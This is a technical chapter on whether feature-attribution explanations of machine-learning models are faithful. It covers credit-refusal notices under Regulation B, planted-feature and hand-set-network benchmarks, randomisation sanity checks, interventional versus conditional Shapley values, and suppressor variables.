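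### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Regulation B implements this duty, which dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The interpretation therefore requires faithfulness, as the term is used here, and does not accept plausibility as a substitute.

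Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which works only if they cannot substitute a harmless reason for the real one. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments, including some on credit, in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender. The notice should also help applicants correct errors in their records or improve their next application.

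Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons listed in a notice to a credit applicant when a complex model makes the decision, and the company later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure, which groups related features into factors that the notice can name, such as credit history, and picks a reference profile that the model would approve. The applicant's predicted risk, in log-odds, is higher than the reference's. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide this difference among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares.

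Choosing reasons in this way amounts to applying a removal test, although the Wells Fargo researchers did not present it as one. Shanklin and colleagues show that it ranks notices in the same order as a test that replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and records how far the risk falls each time. The test scores a notice by the correlation between these falls and the share of the notice's factors that each group contains. This raises the question of whether the law supports the test's comparisons.

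The law gives some support to a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where the application fell short. One of the two example methods in the CFPB's interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable, which may be far better than an applicant needs. But the law does not require the closer reference. The CFPB's other example uses the average of all applicants, and lenders may use any method that gives substantially similar results.

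The law gives much less guidance on factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the record.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
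|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose the 4 points apply if either factor is bad, and both are. Correcting only one changes nothing, so both factors score zero and don't appear in the notice, although their Shapley shares are again 2 each. Treating the two factors as one would give the pair its full 4 points in both cases and put it at the top of the notice. But the lender would have to know about the interaction beforehand, and a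 combined reason might be too vague to help.

Both of the CFPB's example methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional scorecard that adds up points. Factors on such a scorecard do not interact, so the Shapley share and the effect of a single correction are the same. The interpretation also lets lenders name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender with a complex model can therefore comply with the text in more than one way, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open which treatment of interactions is right.

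In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, but the duty to give accurate reasons for decisions remains. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists among them a 2022 circular on notices for decisions by complex algorithms, which had confirmed that the duty applies in full to such decisions, and a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office for small businesses, notes in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

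In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results even if nobody intended them. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over all three changes in October 2026.

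The duty to give accurate reasons is still in the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation. The ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race also remains, and notices are mainly meant to deter this kind of discrimination. But lenders no longer have the CFPB's explicit statement on how the duty to give accurate reasons applies to complex models.

Colorado is adding a different kind of protection. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of data does not show which items mattered, so it is not an explanation. But an applicant who sees the whole list could find the wrong figure for credit use even if the notice mentions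 only missed payments and inquiries.

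## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

A removal test infers what a model relies on from its response to altered inputs, so an odd response to a damaged image can be mistaken for evidence that the removed part was important. Experimenters don't need this inference if they already know what the model relies on. To arrange this, they can change the training data so that only one feature makes high accuracy possible, or set a neural network's weights by hand instead of training it. A weaker check is to randomise a trained network's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on anything the network had learned, but this check does not reveal which features the network used.

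### Forcing a model to use a watermark

Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre has more cancer patients and prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, so the network may learn to look for the timestamp. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature scores would reveal this. They made the rest of the image useless for prediction, because a network given timestamped images could otherwise still rely on the medical signs.

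Their main experiment used photographs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. They gave each photograph a new positive or negative label at random. They then altered the positive photographs, for example by adding a watermark, and left the negative ones unchanged. The bird carries no information about the label, so a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%.

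More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability r and flips otherwise, the expected accuracy without the watermark is at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

A network with a higher expected accuracy must be using the watermark. A network could also beat the bound on a finite test by luck, but the probability of getting at least k of N images right without the watermark is at most

Σₙ₌ₖᴺ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

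With random labels and 200 test images, the chance of getting 190 or more right is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

The network might also use the absence of a watermark. Suppose positive images have one along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. The network could call an image negative because the top edge is clean, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the top edge, where there is nothing to see. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept the union of all the regions that any of the alterations could affect. If the watermark's position varies, this includes every place where it could appear. They then measure how much of the total score falls inside the union:

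share inside = Σ |φᵢ| over pixels in the union / Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels

For a nearly perfect network trained on random labels, this should be close to 100 per cent.

They trained 100 networks, each with one of five image alterations: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. They then tested five explanation methods on the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. The methods were the gradient, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and GradCAM (which scores image regions using a late layer of the network). No method consistently placed nearly all of its score in the right region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its score there when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. Random scores would have placed 40 per cent there.

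The standard of 100 per cent may be slightly too strict, because the accuracy bound concerns the predicted label, while these methods explain a numerical output, which could vary a little with the bird without changing the label. But this doesn't explain why the scores didn't track the network's accuracy during training. As accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the planted alteration, so the share inside the region should rise too. It rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations.

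The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when it was present than when its absence caused a negative prediction. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people need explanations most for the artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues left the original bird partly predictive of the label. With r = 0.7, for example, the bird alone allows at most 70 per cent accuracy. Shapley values should then give the altered region at least 1.5 − r, or 80 per cent, of the credit for a perfect network's accuracy above chance. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for the other alterations did not. The expected share is based on Shapley values for accuracy over many images, not for one output, so this mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than the results with random labels.

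### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, and trained networks that reached over 97 per cent accuracy. They examined attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words, because many researchers had treated these weights as explanations. In one network, articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3 per cent. Looking for the words with the most attention would not have revealed that the network relied only on the articles.

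Models that select words and pass only those to a predictor did much better, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues then made the test harder by making only the articles in one half of each review match the label. The selectors sometimes missed these and selected articles from the other half, which did not help predict the label. Readers would probably think those articles were part of the reason for the prediction.

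Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted more complicated clues by inserting invented words into copies of film reviews and other texts and making those words determine the label. In the simplest case, a single word determined it. In another, the label depended on which of two words came first, so neither word was informative alone. They mixed these examples with ordinary ones and trained two types of language network on them, an LSTM, which reads words in sequence, and BERT, which processes them together.

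They also verified that the networks used the planted words. On texts whose labels depended only on those words, every network trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 per cent, while networks trained on the original data scored 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
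|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 95 | 51 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient, by average | 28 | 28 | 41 | 42 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 83 | 29 | 31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100 | 85 | 98 | 77 |

The methods in the two gradient rows combine the same slopes differently. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient gives a list of slopes for each word, which the user has to reduce to one score. Using the list's length as a vector works very well for BERT. Averaging the slopes lets positive and negative values cancel, and finds fewer than half of the planted words. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used averages, had found single planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

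The best method for one network can be among the worst for the other. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline found every planted word in the LSTM but only 29 per cent of them in BERT. A baseline made of BERT's mask symbol raised this to 71 per cent, still well below the plain gradient's score. A test on one type of network is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for another.

### When the planted answer is wrong

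Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in a 2020 test by Adebayo and others, in which dogs and birds each appeared on their own kind of background. Adebayo and others had shown that a network could classify the pictures from the background alone, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same pictures was also accurate when given only the animal. An explanation that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right, but the test would have counted it as wrong. Cutting out the dog doesn't show whether the network relies on it either, because the hole left in the background has the shape of a dog.

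Even perfect accuracy does not prove that a network uses every planted feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images but used only the objects at the edge. A test that required both would penalise a faithful explanation for leaving out the central objects. Zhou and colleagues' design is less exposed to this problem because it requires the score only to fall inside the union, not to cover all of it.

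### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to design the network as well as the data. Their main network reports which of several known colours covers the most pixels. It identifies a colour with simple arithmetic, using a standard operation called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. To recognise the number 127, the network computes this for i = 126 and subtracts the result for i = 127, which leaves 1 only if x is exactly 127. It does the same for a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results and subtracts 2. The total is positive only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The whole network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, roughly half as many parameters as a small conventional image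 network.

Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally, and the designers know whether it counts for or against a given answer. They graded each method by combining how much of its attribution score falls on relevant pixels with how much of the relevant area it covers. A method had to reach 0.5 out of 1 to pass.

| Method | Setting that passed | Setting that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Baseline in the true background colour | Black baseline |
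| LIME | Image divided by the SAM program | Image divided by the Felzenszwalb program |
| DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP | Signs of the scores ignored | Positive or negative scores judged separately |
| GradCAM | Positive contributions only | None |

Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background, a grey so dark that most people would take it for black, and failed when the baseline was black. With a black baseline, the grey background is part of the difference that the method divides among the pixels, so the failure doesn't mean that it miscalculated. Nobody knows the true baseline for an ordinary photograph, so users cannot tell whether they have chosen one that works.

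Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-set network to check removal tests. They ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the known answer, then compared this ranking with those from three removal tests. When they built the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the rank correlations were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. Without this behaviour, they rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. This confirms that unfamiliar inputs distort removal tests, though the rankings differed even without that distortion.

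Knowing exactly how a network works does not always determine what the scores should be. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of small networks that solve puzzles with letters. One puzzle asks whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. For the string "aacb", Hao counts both copies of "a" and the "b" as relevant. All five methods tested gave wrong scores for at least some of the networks, in this example by highlighting the "c" or missing an "a". Highlighting the "c" is an error. But the two copies of "a" are redundant, so a method that defines relevance as the effect of deleting a single letter should give each a score of zero, and Hao's answer key assumes a different definition.

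### Randomising the weights

Most users cannot redesign their network, but they can randomise the weights in a copy of it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from output to input, and compared the explanations before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the real labels.

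The gradient and GradCAM passed because their scores changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model or training data. Such pictures look convincing because they highlight the bird's outline, which people expect a bird classifier to use. The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The bird remained visible in the scores after several layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately.

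The check became popular, and some researchers used it to rank or reject methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, partly because the check rewards low similarity between the two explanations. Two sets of random noise have very little similarity, so a method that ignored the network and returned new noise each time would get an excellent score. The same effect improves the scores of noisy methods such as the gradient.

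Their other reason is that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay partly the same. If a network's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the later layers can make the output depend on the lake, so the lake should score low both before and after the later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues found that in networks where some connections skip layers, even the outputs remained strongly correlated after they randomised a layer. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation check, but it clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients in their removal test. Removal tests have their own faults, so this result does not show that guided backpropagation is faithful, but it is a reason not to reject a method on the randomisation check alone.

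The choice of task matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its scores differed visibly from those for a random network. So the method does respond to what a network has learned, at least when the picture contains more than one object.

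Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) fixed some of these faults in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version of their test averages the explanations over 50 slightly altered inputs to remove noise. This made the gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes. None of the ten methods did best on every task.

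Researchers still use this check. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random networks as a standard comparison for many kinds of explanation. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a common statistical procedure found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. Researchers have similarly obtained plausible explanations from untrained networks. An explanation that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network is suspect unless there is a good reason for the similarity. The paper calls passing this comparison a low bar, which seems right, because an explanation that does change may still be wrong about what the trained network does.

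### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Dembinsky and colleagues' review lists 50 publications that compare explanations with answers built into artificial data, and 69 that compare them with answers from human annotators.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. Many recent benchmarks still derive their correct answers from the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, generates tables in which most columns are noise, and computes the correct scores from the formula that produced the labels. It evaluates explanations only on rows that the network classifies correctly, about 840 to 920 of every 1,000. The network is then more likely to have learned something like the formula, but it could still be right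 for a different reason. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded picture-book scenes unrelated to the label. A method that highlights the scene is probably wrong, but nobody knows whether the network uses a whole square or only its corners. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from artificial data are trustworthy only when the model is handcrafted too.

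Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get the right answer from the trained model by measuring how far its output falls when one part of the input is missing. They generate pictures, tables and time series from separate parts, such as a bird's wings, so they can leave one out and still have a normal example. This avoids the damaged inputs that spoil most removal tests. They tested nine widely used explanation methods this way and found significant limitations. However, like other tests that remove one part at a time, theirs still sets the correct score for redundant parts close to zero.

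Fewer such tests exist for language models. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Instead of input words, they scored internal features that a second network had extracted from the model's activity. They compared pairs of texts that differed only in an inserted or deleted expression of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at recovering the insertions and 0.520 at locating the deletions. Zhou and colleagues had found the same weakness with absent watermarks. The two experiments used very different models and features, which suggests that attribution methods generally have difficulty with absence.

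*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests methods that audit how language models treat different kinds of people. It takes real answers that Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B gave for invented personas and rebuilds them so that each of a persona's characteristics has a separate effect and combinations have no additional effect. It then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations. Before the shift, any combination that an audit flags is a false alarm. After the shift, the experimenters can also count how many of the chosen combinations the audit finds. The right answers describe the altered data, so the benchmark can show that an audit method works, but not that any of the three models treats a particular combination unfairly.

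Planting can also be used to test other kinds of explanation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) plants invented facts to test methods that trace predictions to training examples, and other researchers plant preferences in language models to check the models' self-reports.

### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that a method that succeeds on a planted feature may fail on a natural one. A watermark occupies a known region and completely determines the label, while the signs of a disease may be faint, spread over an image and correlated with one another. Hand-set networks are even further from those in ordinary use, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not fully resemble trained ones.

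Bastings and colleagues' results support the objection, because a method that found one kind of planted clue did not always find another. In the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found all the planted words when the label depended on one word. When the label depended on two words together, it found between 35 and 92 per cent of them, depending on the texts and the rule. If adding one word to the clue can make this much difference, a good score on a planted word is weak evidence that a method can detect the influence of irony or a reviewer's general tone.

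Defenders of planted tests reply that failure on easy cases is still informative. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method claims to be faithful for a whole class of models, failing on one model in that class refutes the claim, whereas passing on one model proves nothing about the rest. This is correct, but the failure refutes only the general claim. A method that fails on an easy case will not necessarily fail on harder ones, and failure on one model does not reliably predict failure on another. The gradient, scored by length, found only half of the ordered pairs in the LSTM but all of them in BERT. When integrated gradients fails with a black baseline, the cause may be the choice of baseline.

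A planted test is therefore most useful when it closely resembles the case at hand. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train a similar one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their explanation method finds it. A hospital could do this by adding a faint timestamp to its own X-rays and training the same type of network on them. If the method misses the timestamp, its failure to show such marks in the real model is no evidence that the model ignores them. Finding the timestamp would give the hospital some reason to trust the method to detect timestamps, but less reason to trust it to detect a difference in exposure between two scanners.

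## When the model and the data give different answers about a feature

In most planted tests, the model relies on the feature that determines the label. But with ordinary data, a model may ignore a column that carries information about the target (the quantity it predicts, such as whether a borrower defaults), or rely on a column that carries none. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, ask whether a feature score should describe the model or the data. They conclude that it depends on the purpose, and they trace the choice to one step in the calculation of Shapley values.

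### How to fill in an absent feature

The step in question is v(S), the average output when only the features in a set S keep their values from the input. Other values have to stand in for the remaining features, R, and there are two common rules for choosing them:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional rule draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones, so it may combine a height of two metres with a weight of 40 kilograms. The conditional rule averages only over inputs that share the known values. Some papers call these rules marginal and observational, respectively. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules give the same result only when the features are independent.

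Suppose a model computes f(x) = x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. The features are jointly normal, with mean 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The input is x₁ = x₂ = 1. When x₂ is 1, x₁ is 0.8 on average.

| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional rule, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it scores the average, 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores 0.4 even though the model doesn't use it.

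Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, and its interventional score was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, its score was no longer zero and the other features' scores fell. So adding a feature that a model doesn't use can change the model's conditional scores.

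Critics of the conditional rule regard this as an error. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proposes a Dummy axiom, under which a feature that never affects the model's output must score zero. The original Shapley axioms allow the 0.4 because they apply to v, not f, and learning x₂ raises v from 0 to 0.8. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue from causal theory that the interventional rule is the right way to drop a feature. They also point out that SHAP's theoretical justification uses conditional expectations, but its software used interventional ones as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, which Janzing and colleagues think made it worse.

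Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional rule. They object mainly that the interventional rule assumes uncorrelated features, which can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how a developer could exploit this by building a model that relies entirely on racial background for realistic inputs but behaves differently on unrealistic ones. The interventional calculation also runs the model on the unrealistic inputs, so the scores can give race no credit. Such an explanation is unfaithful because race determined every real decision.

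The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs, but it requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, errors in that estimate carry over into the scores. Researchers have not agreed on which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the interventional one, while *ExplainerPFN* lists the interventional version as the default in Kernel SHAP, a widely used program.

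### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues illustrate their view with one case for each rule. In the first, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. They trained a model on data from the online lender LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by their scores under each rule. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

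This result was almost certain in advance because, for a linear model, the interventional score of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ is its mean. This is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature moves to its mean. The case still illustrates a practical point, which is that an applicant gains nothing from changing a feature the model ignores.

In the second case, a scientist wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug and isn't interested in the model itself. Chen and colleagues used real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Ranking the genes by either conditional or interventional scores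 found more of the 40 than chance would, and the conditional ranking found more than the interventional one. If the Lasso picks a gene correlated with the true one, conditional scores still give the true gene some credit.

The scientist could also change the model. Chen and colleagues report that with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, even interventional scores divide the credit among those features. They conclude that the interventional rule suits most uses of explanations, since most people want to explain the model.

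That is also the better rule for faithfulness, which concerns what caused the output. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), defenders of conditional scores say they measure dependence on the information a feature carries, not on the feature's place in the formula. The 0.4 is correct in that sense and could help an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed an applicant's race from other columns. Chen and colleagues mention this use but add that checking the correlations directly would also work.

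Some critics think the dispute distracts from a larger problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values are of limited use for models with interactions, even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, each feature's Shapley value is always half of the output. If the features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

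### Features that only cancel noise

Either rule can give the highest score to a feature that is independent of the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a target Y and a feature X₂ are independent, and a second feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features and is always right, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. X₂ carries no information about Y by itself, but the model needs it to remove the noise from X₁. Such features are called suppressor variables.

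Cases where a feature affects a model's predictions but is unrelated to the outcome probably occur often in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can diagnose the disease better by adjusting each reading for the patient's age. Age then affects the predictions, although older patients are no more likely to have the disease.

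Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2. If all the means are zero, the interventional scores are −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. They correctly add up to the output of 1, but X₂ scores highest even though it is unrelated to the target. The conditional rule has the same problem. If Y and X₂ are normal with equal variances, its scores are 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so the suppressor gets all the credit. This happens because X₂ is uninformative alone but very informative once X₁ is known, and Shapley values average over both orders of adding the features.

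*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a similar problem with two features and correlated noise. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top features does not reliably exclude it.

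Removal tests support these scores, correctly showing that the model needs X₂. In the example, replacing X₂ with its mean lowers the output from 1 to −2, while replacing X₁ raises it to 3, so comprehensiveness ranks X₂ first. ROAR, which retrains the model, would also show a large drop in performance when X₂ is removed. With equal variances, a new model that has only X₁ can explain half of the variation in Y, whereas the original explained all of it.

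If someone edits the X₂ column and leaves X₁ alone, the model's output changes. But if X₂ changes in the world, X₁ moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the output stays at Y. Haufe and colleagues therefore question whether it makes sense to say that the model bases its decision on X₂.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want a method to satisfy what they call the statistical association property, which requires any feature the method scores as important to be statistically dependent on the target. A method can satisfy this property and still give a low score to a feature that is related to the target. They consider the property necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

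They argue that people who use explanations already assume it. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature known to be unrelated to the disease may dismiss a model that works well. A biologist who looks for new disease genes among the top scores will waste experiments on suppressors. Someone who treats a high-scoring feature as a target for intervention may change the prediction without changing the patient's condition. In hiring, a large weight on sex could mean that the model discriminates or that it is removing the effect of sex from another measurement, and we can't tell which from the score.

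In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) measured how common the problem is using 100 generated datasets of small images. The signal appeared only on the left side, while a distracting pattern covered the top left and top right corners. Most explanation methods highlighted the top right corner, which contained nothing related to the label. Even when the classifier was almost always right, LIME levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Pattern method came close to 1.

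Pattern, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014 for linear models, replaces each weight with a covariance:

scoreⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X))

In the example f(X) = Y, so X₁ gets the variance of Y and X₂ gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method fits a linear surrogate around one input, as LIME does. It then computes how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

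In a test problem with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂ and x₃ is a suppressor. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial scores, and PatternLocal reduced its score to almost zero. PatternLocal also did best on most of the artificial images tested. The exception was shapes that moved and rotated against correlated noise, where simple edge detectors, which ignore the model, did as well or better. PatternLocal also needs training examples close to the input, with corresponding parts in the same place, which is realistic for brain scans but not for holiday photographs.

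This three-feature problem also shows a weakness in the association property. The sign of s₁ × s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever s₁ is, so x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the label too. Read literally, the property means that none of the three features should get a high score, even though x₁ and x₂ together contain the signal. PatternLocal does score x₁ and x₂, because they are related to the output within a small neighbourhood. The property needs a local version, or one for groups of features, before it can handle labels that depend on combinations of features.

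Pattern can also violate the property if the model is bad. For example, a poorly trained model might output X₂ alone. The model's output would then have a positive covariance with X₂, so Pattern would mark X₂ as important even though X₂ is independent of Y. Haufe and colleagues therefore say that these methods have the property only under certain conditions.

### Whether a suppressor's high score is wrong

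The score of 3 can be defended as accurate, because the model adds X₂ to its output and 3 is the amount it adds. On this view, the mistake occurs when a reader treats a fact about the model as a fact about the disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves distinguish a feature's influence on the model from its relation to the target. *Null importance* (2026) likewise distinguishes causal relevance from both statistical association and usefulness for prediction, so a feature can be important in one sense and not in another.

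The two examples make it possible to compare the methods directly. The table assumes variances of 1.

| | f = x₁, with x₂ correlated but unused | f = X₁ + X₂, with X₂ a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the second feature? | No | Yes |
| Is the second feature related to the output? | Yes | No |
| Interventional score of the second feature | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional score of the second feature | 0.4 | 1 |
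| Pattern score of the second feature | 0.8 | 0 |

In both cases, interventional scores correctly show whether the model uses a feature, while Pattern correctly shows whether the feature is associated with the target. The conditional score is positive in both cases, so it can't establish use or association by itself. A developer who relied on Pattern to find unused columns would wrongly delete X₂ from the second model, which fails without it.

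The reply is right that a method is unfaithful if it gives X₂ a score of zero, because the model uses X₂. But Haufe and colleagues are right that readers misread the scores, and a warning is unlikely to be enough when so many uses depend on the misreading. Printing each feature's association with the target next to its score would help. A doctor who saw a score of 3 for age beside an association of 0 might suspect a suppressor, or would at least know that age matters to the model for some reason other than being a risk factor.

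### Near-duplicate features

Suppose two training runs produce equally accurate models, f = x₁ and g = x₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, as before. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the interventional scores are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Both are faithful, but they attribute the prediction to different features. The conditional scores, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), are closer together, but the ranking of the features still reverses.

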